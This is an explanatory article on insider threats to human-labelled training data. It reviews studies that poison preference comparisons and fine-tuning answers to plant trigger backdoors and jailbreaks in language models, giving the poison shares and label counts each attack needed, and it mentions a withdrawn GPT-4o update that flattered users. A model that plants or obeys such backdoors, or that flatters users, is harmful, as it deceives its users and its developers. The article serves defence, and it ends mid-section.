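# Insider threats to machine-learning datasets: vetting human labellers and limiting any one labeller's influence

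## How human labels reach a model, and who counts as an insider

Many of the examples that machine-learning systems learn from come with an answer supplied by a person. For instance, a radiographer marks a scan as showing a fracture, or a contractor picks the better of two chatbot replies. These answers are labels, and the people who give them are labellers (research papers often say "annotators"). Developers train a model to reproduce the labels, or to score well by them, so the people who set the labels partly determine how the model behaves. An insider threat to a dataset is the risk that someone with legitimate access to this work uses it to change the model on purpose. Insiders don't need to break in, because their job is to decide what goes into the dataset. Developers can guard against this threat by vetting the people they take on and by limiting any one labeller's influence.

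### Kinds of label

The simplest label is a class, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "fracture" or "no fracture". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives the labelled class a higher probability on that item. Language models also learn from written answers. In supervised fine-tuning, a labeller writes the reply a good assistant would give to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce that text. Labellers who write answers have the most freedom, because every word they type goes into training.

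Rating an answer requires less from a labeller than writing one. The labeller scores the answer on a scale, for accuracy or tone, for example. In a preference comparison, the labeller sees one prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noted that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than example answers written by experts, which helps to explain why developers came to rely on them.

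Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are also labellers, though nobody hired them, and their clicks may skew a model even when they act in good faith. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that used these clicks as an extra training signal. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, and that users' clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift in the model's behaviour.

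### From comparisons to a trained model

A comparison records only which answer won. To train on it, developers turn wins into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

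The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

A reward model learns these scores. Developers typically take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs one number per answer. They then train it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If a labeller marked A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. Next, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Labels therefore affect the main model indirectly, through the reward model, which also scores answers to prompts no labeller has seen.

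Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the hidden score can be rewritten in terms of the main model's own probabilities:

r(A) = β × log(probability of A now / probability of A in the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Both answers have the same prompt, so the last term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes an objective on which the developer can train the main model directly. Training on each comparison raises the probability of the answer the labeller chose and lowers that of the other. The change is larger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label.

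Neither procedure, in its standard form, accounts for who gave a label, so both treat a saboteur's comparison the same way as a careful pharmacist's.

### Where people still label in 2026

Leading developers still buy human labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says that chats on which users give feedback may also be used in training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals. These statements give no count of labellers or labels, so an outsider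 cannot tell what share of training relies on them.

Elsewhere, automatic checks have replaced human markers. A computer can test whether code compiles and gives the right output, so a model can practise by trial and error without anyone marking each attempt. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a 凤凰网 feature on people who train AI systems, points out that there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week.

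Such a written list of criteria is called a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where a program cannot verify the answer. Rubrics also let an AI system replace the labeller. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model gives each answer no credit, half credit or full credit on every criterion, does this three times, and keeps the median. A weighted sum of those scores then determines the pairs of better and worse answers on which the main model trains, without any person comparing the answers.

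Scoring answers against written rubrics moves the human contribution to an earlier point, where fewer people make it and each of them decides more. Six experts wrote all the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), three for travel planning and three for research and academic writing. That was a research project, so it is no guide to staffing at a large laboratory. In general, though, a criterion has more influence than a comparison, because it applies to every answer the judge scores against it rather than to a single pair. Comparisons are still used. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write rubrics, with human preferences as the primary signal.

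### From developer to labeller

Developers often do not employ the people who label their data. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, used public sources to count at least 30 intermediary companies supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone apparently used 18. Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms with staff and offices, and others are crowdwork platforms that pass tasks to remote contractors. The count is probably too low, because developers rarely name their suppliers; Amazon, Google and Meta declined to do so in 2025.

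The chain can include more companies. A worker called Katya, a pseudonym, in the 凤凰网 feature answered one company's advertisement, which led her to Mercor. Mercor put her on a project for a customer that managers called only "the client". Several hundred people on the project wrote prompts, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them, and other workers later reviewed the results. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines.

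Developers that get labellers through a supplier sometimes still run the labelling software themselves. A worker at the outsourcing firm Sama told Arends that she and her colleagues did their work for Meta entirely in Meta's own tools, while Sama only tracked their time. This arrangement can give the developer a full record of who labelled what, even though it employs none of the labellers. If the supplier runs the tools and delivers a finished file, the developer has only the information the supplier chooses to pass on.

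Instructions travel down the same chain. The researchers behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) briefed their supplier, Scale AI, with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. A biased instruction, or a handful of skewed examples, would have shaped the work of every labeller on the project, each of whom could have followed it in good faith. Arrangements differ between projects, but the powers of each role are roughly these:

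| Role | What the person can change | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline or rubric writer | The definition of a good answer | Every item under that guideline |
| Project manager | Who works on which items | Every item the manager assigns |
| Labeller who writes answers | The full text of an answer | That labeller's own items |
| Labeller who compares answers | Which of two fixed answers counts as better | That labeller's own items |
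| Reviewer | Other people's labels, by correcting or rejecting them | Every item the reviewer sees |
| Data administrator | Stored labels, after the work is done | Potentially the whole dataset |

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone whose authorised access to the labelling work lets them alter the dataset. This includes a developer's own staff, independent contractors, subcontractors' workers and everyone listed in the table, regardless of employment status. A member of the public who clicks thumbs down is not an insider, even though the click may be used in training, because nobody assigned them the work and the developer has no say over who they are.

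People who plant text on the web are outsiders too. OpenAI and Anthropic train on pages that their crawlers collect, and anyone can publish a page and hope a crawler finds it. Researchers call both this and sabotage by labellers data poisoning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as injecting malicious examples into a dataset to manipulate the resulting model. But the defences differ, because a developer can vet labellers, decide which items each one receives and trace each label to an account. It can filter web pages but cannot interview the people who wrote them.

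Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an insider who marks which of two answers is preferred but cannot change the prompt or the answers. They call this arguably the most realistic form of attack on preference data. However, they also assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which is less realistic because a labeller working through a queue would not normally see it.

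Deliberate mislabelling means giving labels one believes to be wrong in order to change the model. A labeller who misreads a dosage table makes an error, but believes the label is right. One who rushes through a batch to finish in time may know that some answers are wrong, but is not trying to change the model. Pay can encourage such haste. A contractor in bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that cut the time for each task, after which workers who ran over lost the pay.

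Sincere disagreement is the hardest of these to tell from sabotage because it is so common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports average agreement of about 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the most difficult pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Even the researchers agreed on only about 65% of the most difficult pairs, though this rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

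The right label can also depend on the instructions. Labellers on the 2022 project had instructions to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An honest labeller could therefore prefer one response in a pair for training and the other for evaluation. A label that looks wrong is weak evidence against the labeller until someone has checked which instructions applied.

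### What a mislabeller may be after

An insider may want to make the model worse overall, out of a grievance or on behalf of a competitor. This damage tends to show in ordinary test scores because it affects answers on every subject.

A targeted change alters the model's behaviour on only one subject. The model might recommend one company's product, for example, or unsafe doses of one medicine. Test scores averaged over many subjects can stay the same, so the developer will notice the change only by testing the model on that subject.

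A backdoor is a narrower aim still, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen signal, the trigger, and then produces what the attacker wanted. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to come across it. The insider's role matters particularly for this aim. Unlike a labeller who writes prompts or answers, someone who only marks preferences cannot put a trigger into the prompts and has to use what the assigned items already contain.

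### An illustrative dataset

The worked calculations use an invented example. A developer has 100,000 preference comparisons, each labelled once, and divides them equally among 250 labellers, so each labels 400. Only ten of the labellers are qualified to judge the 2,000 comparisons that concern medicine doses. Those ten share the medical comparisons equally, so each labels 200 medical comparisons and 200 general ones.

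Each labeller controls 0.4% of the dataset. A qualified labeller also controls 10% of the labels on comparisons about doses, and reversing all 200 of those labels would change only 0.2% of the dataset.

Ordinary disagreement between labellers can easily hide deliberate mislabelling. Suppose, in the same illustrative dataset, that honest labellers agree on 73% of comparisons and one labeller reverses 40 of her 400 labels, picked at random. Her expected agreement with a colleague falls to about 68% (0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%), which is still within the range that the 2020 summarisation study found among its ordinary labellers. The developer could not measure her agreement rate in this dataset, because each comparison has only one label.

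## What deliberate mislabelling has been shown to do

To study sabotage by labellers, researchers alter part of a public dataset, train a model on the altered copy and compare it with a model trained on the original. The outcome depends heavily on what the attacker can change. Attackers who could only reverse preferences have needed thousands of labels to produce a clear effect, while those who could also write prompts have sometimes needed only a few hundred.

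### Reversing preferences and nothing else

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested what a labeller could do only by marking preferences in *RLHFPoison*. They used LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. They aimed to make the model write longer answers, which cost users more because commercial providers charge by length. They reversed 5% of the preferences (about 16,500, if the percentage applies to the whole dataset), trained a reward model on the altered data, and used it to train the main model.

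The clean model's answers averaged 63 tokens (words or parts of words), while the poisoned model's averaged 86. The poisoned model gave the longer answer on 73% of test prompts. As a control, the researchers reversed the same share of preferences, chosen at random from the pairs that suited the aim. Answers then averaged 74 tokens and were longer than the clean model's on 57% of prompts, so careful selection accounted for much of the effect. Selection also limited the side effects. A separate classifier rated 7.4% of the clean model's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% after the selected reversals and 13.7% after the random ones.

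Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor without editing any prompts. Their trigger was a feature that many questions in the dataset already had. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70% of prompts with that feature and on 54% of those without it. A labeller who cannot write prompts can still create a backdoor if the items they are assigned happen to contain a usable trigger.

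However, the researchers selected the labels by searching the whole dataset and scoring its contents with a reward model trained on honest labels. A labeller would normally have neither the full dataset nor such a model, so the random reversals, which had a much weaker effect, are a better guide to what a labeller could achieve.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) had a more ambitious aim than longer answers. They tried to make models give harmful answers in general. They trained with DPO on the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that most of the later experiments also use. In Mistral 7B, reversing 25% of the preferences, selected with the help of a model trained on clean data, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Reversing half the labels at random leaves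 no consistent preference for either kind of answer, so the selected reversals did roughly as much damage as removing all the information from the labels. But the attack took more than 10,000 reversals, far more than one person would supply on a large project.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) says these attacks are hard because the attacker has to work with the existing pairs and cannot easily predict how a single reversal will affect the trained model. The paper's theory covers a simplified form of DPO, in which reversing one label changes the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, so the direct effects of several reversals on that signal add up. Kusaka and colleagues study the related problem of finding the fewest reversals that produce a given reward model.

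### Writing the prompts as well

Some projects, including the one that produced the HH-RLHF dataset, ask the same person to write a prompt and then judge the answers to it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a dishonest worker on that project could have done. Their simulated labeller writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attack is intended to produce a model that complies with harmful requests on any subject when the trigger is present and refuses them otherwise.

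The reward model was easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr tested how often it gave the safer of two answers the higher score, using about 2,200 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on clean data did so 73% of the time. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the dataset, accuracy fell to about 43% when the trigger was present and stayed at about 75% when it was not. At 5% poisoning, accuracy with the trigger fell to 28%. An ordinary accuracy test, run without the trigger, would not have shown either drop.

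The main model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters against poisoned reward models and compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared in both sizes only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. At 4%, the reward model ranked about 70% of triggered pairs the wrong way round, but the backdoor did not appear in the main model.

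The gap arises because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the main model generates. If the main model almost never produces a harmful answer, even a badly corrupted reward model has little to reward. More poisoned prompts give the main model more chances to produce one. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that this kind of training is robust to bad labels because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among honest labellers. They thought the share of poisoned data they needed was likely to be impractical for a real attacker.

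A share of 3% was enough when the main model was trained on the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when all the poisoned conversations were about a single harmful topic, but the attack then had little effect on other topics. All these results assume that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning, and does not check the labels.

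Rando and Tramèr's main experiments also helped the attacker by including the poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning that came before the reward model, although they report that the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues later separated the two stages, using four newer models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons used for the reward model produced almost no harmful answers by itself. The attack succeeded in all but the smallest model when the researchers also poisoned 2% of the refusals used in supervised fine-tuning (90 written answers). Sanderson and colleagues judged the answers by hand, while Rando and Tramèr scored them with a clean reward model, but both studies indicate that a labeller who only supplies prompts and comparisons will struggle to change a model trained by reinforcement learning.

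DPO offers less protection, because the main model trains on the comparisons directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a trigger combined with randomly selected reversals needed about 4–5% of the data to work, but that selected reversals had a similar effect with only 0.5%, or 212 comparisons. Their figures for Llama 2 7B support this on only one of two measures. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged 3.4 after five passes through the data for both 0.5% selected reversals and 4% random ones, compared with 2.3 for 0.5% random ones. On the other measure, based on a clean reward model, the selected 0.5% scored 2.5, while random reversals scored 3.0 at 4% and 4.3 at 5%.

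As before, selecting those 212 comparisons required a model trained on the whole clean dataset, and the best choices differed between models. The top 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost nothing in common with either. An insider who doesn't know which model the developer will train could not rely on this method.

A small share of poisoned comparisons can also be enough when they are chosen at random. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests of DPO on their smallest model, poisoning a random 1.5% of comparisons (about 640) made the model give harmful answers to 93% of triggered requests, and poisoning 2% (about 850) raised this to 100%. A developer that uses DPO should therefore expect that fewer dishonest labellers could compromise its model than if it trained a separate reward model.

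The effect of mislabelling also depends on the type of behaviour. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran DPO on 22 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One attack used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It added a trigger to the prompts in 5% of the comparisons and swapped the better and worse answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automatic scorer's scale. Honesty fell by at most 12 points, and in several models it hardly changed.

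Some backdoors also responded to triggers that had not appeared in training. In one test, Fu and colleagues used dates as triggers, poisoning only the examples with later dates. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with the clean dates and 27 with the poisoned ones. With two even later, unseen dates, it scored 28 and 32. Someone testing for a suspected backdoor may therefore not need the exact trigger, but users may also set off the backdoor in situations the attacker did not plan.

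### One user's ratings

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have similar powers to a labeller who writes prompts and rates the model's replies, though they are not insiders. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one such user trying to teach a model something false. The user writes prompts that make the model give the false answer some of the time, and approves that answer whenever it appears.

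Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO, a method that uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than comparisons. In the basic set-up, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest represented ordinary feedback.

In one test, researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that an invented animal was real and one that denied it existed. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the researchers would later ask. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

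These increases are large, but there were only two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. The 51% result is consistent with a model that no longer favours either option, and only the 65% result suggests a preference for the false claim. The model chose false statements 97% of the time when the researchers put them directly into the training data, which no ordinary user could do.

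The attack also worked with invented financial news, increasing how often the model chose false headlines from 34% to about 81%. In a separate test with insecure code, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time.

The results were different when the model had to write its own answers. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them from the attacker, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Some false answers appeared only in a preliminary run in which the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and they made up 16% of the total. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of its solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

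This limit matters because people mostly ask chatbots to write answers, not to choose between two statements. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a related gap in models trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. Poisoned pairs made up 10% of the comparisons and taught the models to express a negative view of AI when a trigger was present. The attack made the models give such answers to new prompts more often, but the preference they learned from the pairs only partly carried over to what they wrote. Tests that ask a model to choose between fixed answers can therefore exaggerate the harm users would see.

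Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO. They described the effects as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for the multiple-choice test and 5% for written answers. These results support the claim that the attack is possible under DPO, but not that it is equally strong.

### Writing whole answers

Labellers who write answers can put unwanted content directly into the training data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who wants a model to mention a particular company, organisation or group positively or negatively. They had another language model write such answers, which closely resembled the originals, and added comparisons containing them to two public datasets.

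The researchers added 2,000 comparisons (4.6%) to a subset of HH-RLHF that had about 44,000, and 3,500 (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 from Reddit. They also used the preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, the main model (11 billion parameters) generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers repeated this three times.

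The experiments covered six targets, two attitudes (positive and negative) and two datasets. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, meaning that the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. Positive mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six targets on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on the Reddit data. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3% of answers. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons was unchanged, at about 72%.

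The model mentioned the target even when it was irrelevant to the question, so such obvious advertising would soon be noticed. Baumgärtner and colleagues accept that a real attacker might prefer a more selective attack. They also tested an attack that corrupted only the written answers. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked one with the planted content until most of the answers contained it. They therefore suggest using separate sources for the reward model's comparisons and the answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

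Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24,500 written answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they replaced 2% of the refusals with harmful answers and added a trigger to the prompts, the model complied with over 90% of requests containing the trigger. Later training on clean comparisons, with either direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, reduced that rate to nearly zero.

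The backdoor returned if someone had also poisoned the comparisons. On the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave a 100% success rate with DPO. That is about 22 written answers and 425 comparisons, fewer items in total than the 640 comparisons that achieved 93% alone. A person who works on both tasks is therefore more dangerous than the results for either task alone would suggest. Poisoning both stages was less effective when two attackers used different triggers. The earlier backdoor then had a small effect after DPO and no detectable effect after reinforcement learning.

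*PoisonBench* shows that the same attack can affect models very differently. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues edited the preferred answer in 3% of HH-RLHF comparisons so that it mentioned a company or political subject, and added a trigger to the prompt. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger increased mentions by 0.7 percentage points in one model and by 82 points in another. In Llama-3-8B, the increase was 86 points for one subject and 6 points for another. Larger models were more resistant in some families and less resistant in others, so a developer cannot judge its own risk from another model's result.

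### Does the number of poisoned labels matter, or their share?

A developer can protect a dataset by adding honest labels if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the total. Ten times as many honest labels would then require ten times as many poisoned ones. The extra labels will not help if the attacker needs to poison only a fixed number.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples. The experiments covered pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning, but not preference labels, where an honest labeller may contradict the saboteur on a similar pair.

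Hillel and colleagues come closest to testing this for feedback. In the financial news experiment, they varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings separately and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. They suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other matters and do not counteract them.

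That explanation is plausible for a subject that hardly anyone else rates, but less so for one that honest labellers also cover, because their labels would contradict the false ones. The result also comes from multiple-choice tests and single ratings rather than comparisons, so it does not establish that a fixed number of reversed preferences would change what a model writes.

Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number. Two passes through the prompts with 3% poisoned expose the main model to more poisoned prompts than one pass with 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But training on the same prompt twice is not equivalent to training on two different ones, and they never changed the size of the dataset.

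Most other experiments cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because they use a dataset of fixed size, where both rise together. This applies to the main tests by Fu, Pathmanathan, Sanderson and their colleagues. *Best-of-Venom* offers a rough comparison, as it poisoned fairly similar numbers of comparisons in two datasets but very different shares, with 2,000 (4.6%) in HH-RLHF and 3,500 (1%) in the larger Reddit dataset. The poisoned reward models preferred the planted answers to the original preferred ones about equally often, at 88% and 90%. This may not mean that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned comparisons, because the attack on the Reddit data had a smaller preference to shift. Clean reward models already preferred the planted answers 65% of the time there, compared with 22% on HH-RLHF.

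The question is also unsettled in theory. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them. It also cites later work on attacks that reverse a small, carefully selected set of existing comparisons.

In the illustrative dataset, each labeller supplies 400 of the 100,000 comparisons. The table shows how many dishonest labellers it would take to match the poisoning in each experiment, first by the number of poisoned examples and then by their share of the dataset. These figures apply if the labellers reverse every label they give and, where the attack needs a trigger, can also write prompts.

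| Experiment | Poisoned comparisons | Power needed | Labellers to match the number | Labellers to match the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: reward model | 212 (0.5%) | Prompts and labels | 1 | 2 |
| Rando and Tramèr: main model | About 2,100 (5%) | Prompts and labels | 6 | 13 |
| Sanderson and colleagues: DPO | About 850 (2%) | Prompts and labels | 3 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues: longer answers | About 16,500 (5%) | Labels only, selected from the whole dataset | 42 | 13 |
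| Pathmanathan and colleagues: harmful answers without a trigger | About 10,600 (25%) | Labels only, selected from the whole dataset | 27 | 63 |

One dishonest labeller in this dataset could corrupt the reward model only if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. One labeller could not achieve any of the other results on either assumption. A small group who can write prompts might manage more, particularly against DPO.

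The relationship that Fu and colleagues measured also suggests that a single labeller would have little effect on the model as a whole. They varied the share of poisoned comparisons, r, from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency, f, with which the model mentioned the planted subject. For one subject in Llama-3-8B, the curve was

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41.

If r is a fraction and the logarithms are natural, which fits the paper's other results, the curve gives a frequency of about 0.06% with no poison. An attacker who controlled 0.4% of the data, like one labeller in the illustrative dataset, would raise it to about 0.11%. At 3% the frequency reaches 4.5%, and at 5% it is close to 80%. Nearly all the increase comes at the higher shares, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. The curve describes one subject in one model, and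 the attacker could edit answers as well as labels.

A labeller may still have considerable influence over a narrow subject. In the illustrative dataset, ten labellers are qualified to judge medicine doses, and each controls 10% of the labels on that subject. None of these experiments tested what happens when someone reverses a tenth of the labels on one topic and honest colleagues supply the rest. Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack is the closest, but it poisoned 3% of the whole dataset, so the poisoned share of conversations on that topic must have been higher.

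### From experiments to paid labellers

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Most had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two sizes they tested, and Fu and colleagues found no consistent trend with size. This is too little evidence to predict how a leading commercial model would respond. Hillel and colleagues prompted GPT-5, a commercial model, to produce the planted answer, and it did so about 43% of the time. They could not train it on the resulting feedback, so this shows only that a user could complete the first step of the attack.

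Commercial developers may also filter feedback, compare labellers with one another or limit how much one account can contribute. Outside researchers cannot measure these safeguards, and most of the experiments had none. Developers increasingly use automatic checks in training, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that if a model is rewarded only for passing a rule-based check, there are no preference labels to poison.

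The reliance on HH-RLHF is another weakness. In that dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers, and nobody else judged the same pair. Results from such a dataset are weak evidence about projects that give those jobs to different people or collect several labels for each item.

The figures above all come from experiments in which researchers chose which labels to change, knew how many they had changed, and often had information a labeller would lack. None comes from a confirmed case of sabotage by a paid labeller. The experiments can indicate how much damage a given amount of mislabelling might do, but not how often labellers attempt it or whether anyone has succeeded against a deployed model.

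Wang and colleagues base their concern on incentives, citing the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which almost any rule for choosing among three or more options will sometimes reward a person for misreporting a preference. This gives labellers a possible motive, but it is not evidence that any of them have acted on it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is not an example of deliberate mislabelling either, because the company did not suggest that anyone had set out to corrupt the model.

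A real case would also be hard to prove, because a reversed preference looks just like honest disagreement. Investigators would need other evidence of intent, such as messages or payments. A lack of public cases therefore would not show that sabotage is rare.

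## Measuring how much influence one labeller has

The attack experiments give a rough idea of how many poisoned labels it takes to change a model. To apply those results to its own dataset, a developer needs to know how many labels each person controls, on which subjects, and how much the model depends on them. Counting labels is quick and needs no model training. Measuring their effect on the model takes far more computation, so developers can use the counts to decide which labellers to examine.

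### Shares of the labels

The simplest measure is a labeller's share of the whole dataset, which is 0.4% for everyone in the illustrative example. Real shares vary because some people work faster or for longer. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) describes a "data flooding" attack, in which one adversary supplies false labels that far outnumber those from honest labellers. A project that pays per task and sets no cap on anyone's share makes this attack possible.

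The count should reflect how much each label weighs in training, which may differ from the number of rows in the file. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. The researchers processed all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged the loss (the quantity that training reduces) over them, so a long ranking counted about as much as a short one. A simple count of comparisons would therefore exaggerate the influence of anyone who received long rankings.

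Labellers may also decide whether a comparison is used. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF data. Labellers indicated how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. A dishonest labeller could have kept a comparison out of the dataset by claiming almost no preference. A full count of a labeller's influence would include these discarded labels.

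The next measure is the labeller's share within each subject. In the illustrative dataset, a labeller qualified to judge medicine doses has 10% of the labels on that subject, 25 times her share of the whole dataset. The result depends on how finely the developer divides the subjects. If each comparison were its own subject, anyone who labelled one alone would have a 100% share of it. It is more useful to choose subjects on which a wrong answer would do harm and which have enough labels for the shares to be informative.

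Reviewers and guideline writers need their own entries, because a count based only on who first gave each label would put their shares at zero. Suppose the developer in our example adds five reviewers, each of whom can change the labels on 20,000 comparisons. One reviewer, a pharmacist, receives all the dose comparisons. Someone else writes the guideline for judging doses.

| Person | Labels they can affect, as a share of the dataset | Share of dose labels |
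|---|---|---|
| Labeller without a medical qualification | 0.4% | 0% |
| Labeller qualified to judge doses | 0.4% | 10% |
| Reviewer who is a pharmacist | 20% | 100% |
| Writer of the dose guideline | 2% | 100% |

The guideline writer has less direct control than the reviewer, since labellers may ignore or question a strange instruction. But a misleading guideline that changed the label on only 30% of the dose comparisons would alter 600 labels, three times as many as a qualified labeller could reverse. The InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they concluded that the models were partly aligned to their own preferences as a result. They did not measure the size of this effect.

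### A concentration index

To compare datasets, or to follow one dataset over time, it helps to combine the shares into a single number. One way is to square each labeller's share and add up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Its inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally productive labellers who would give the same H. In the illustrative dataset, H is 250 × 0.004² = 0.004, equivalent to 250 equal labellers. For dose comparisons, H is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, equivalent to ten.

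The index, unlike a headcount, rises when the work is divided less evenly. If one of the ten qualified labellers did half the dose comparisons and the other nine shared the rest equally, H would rise to about 0.28, equivalent to fewer than four labellers doing equal shares, although ten people would still be working on the subject. The developer should also report the largest single share, since it can differ greatly between two datasets with the same index.

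### How concentrated real datasets are

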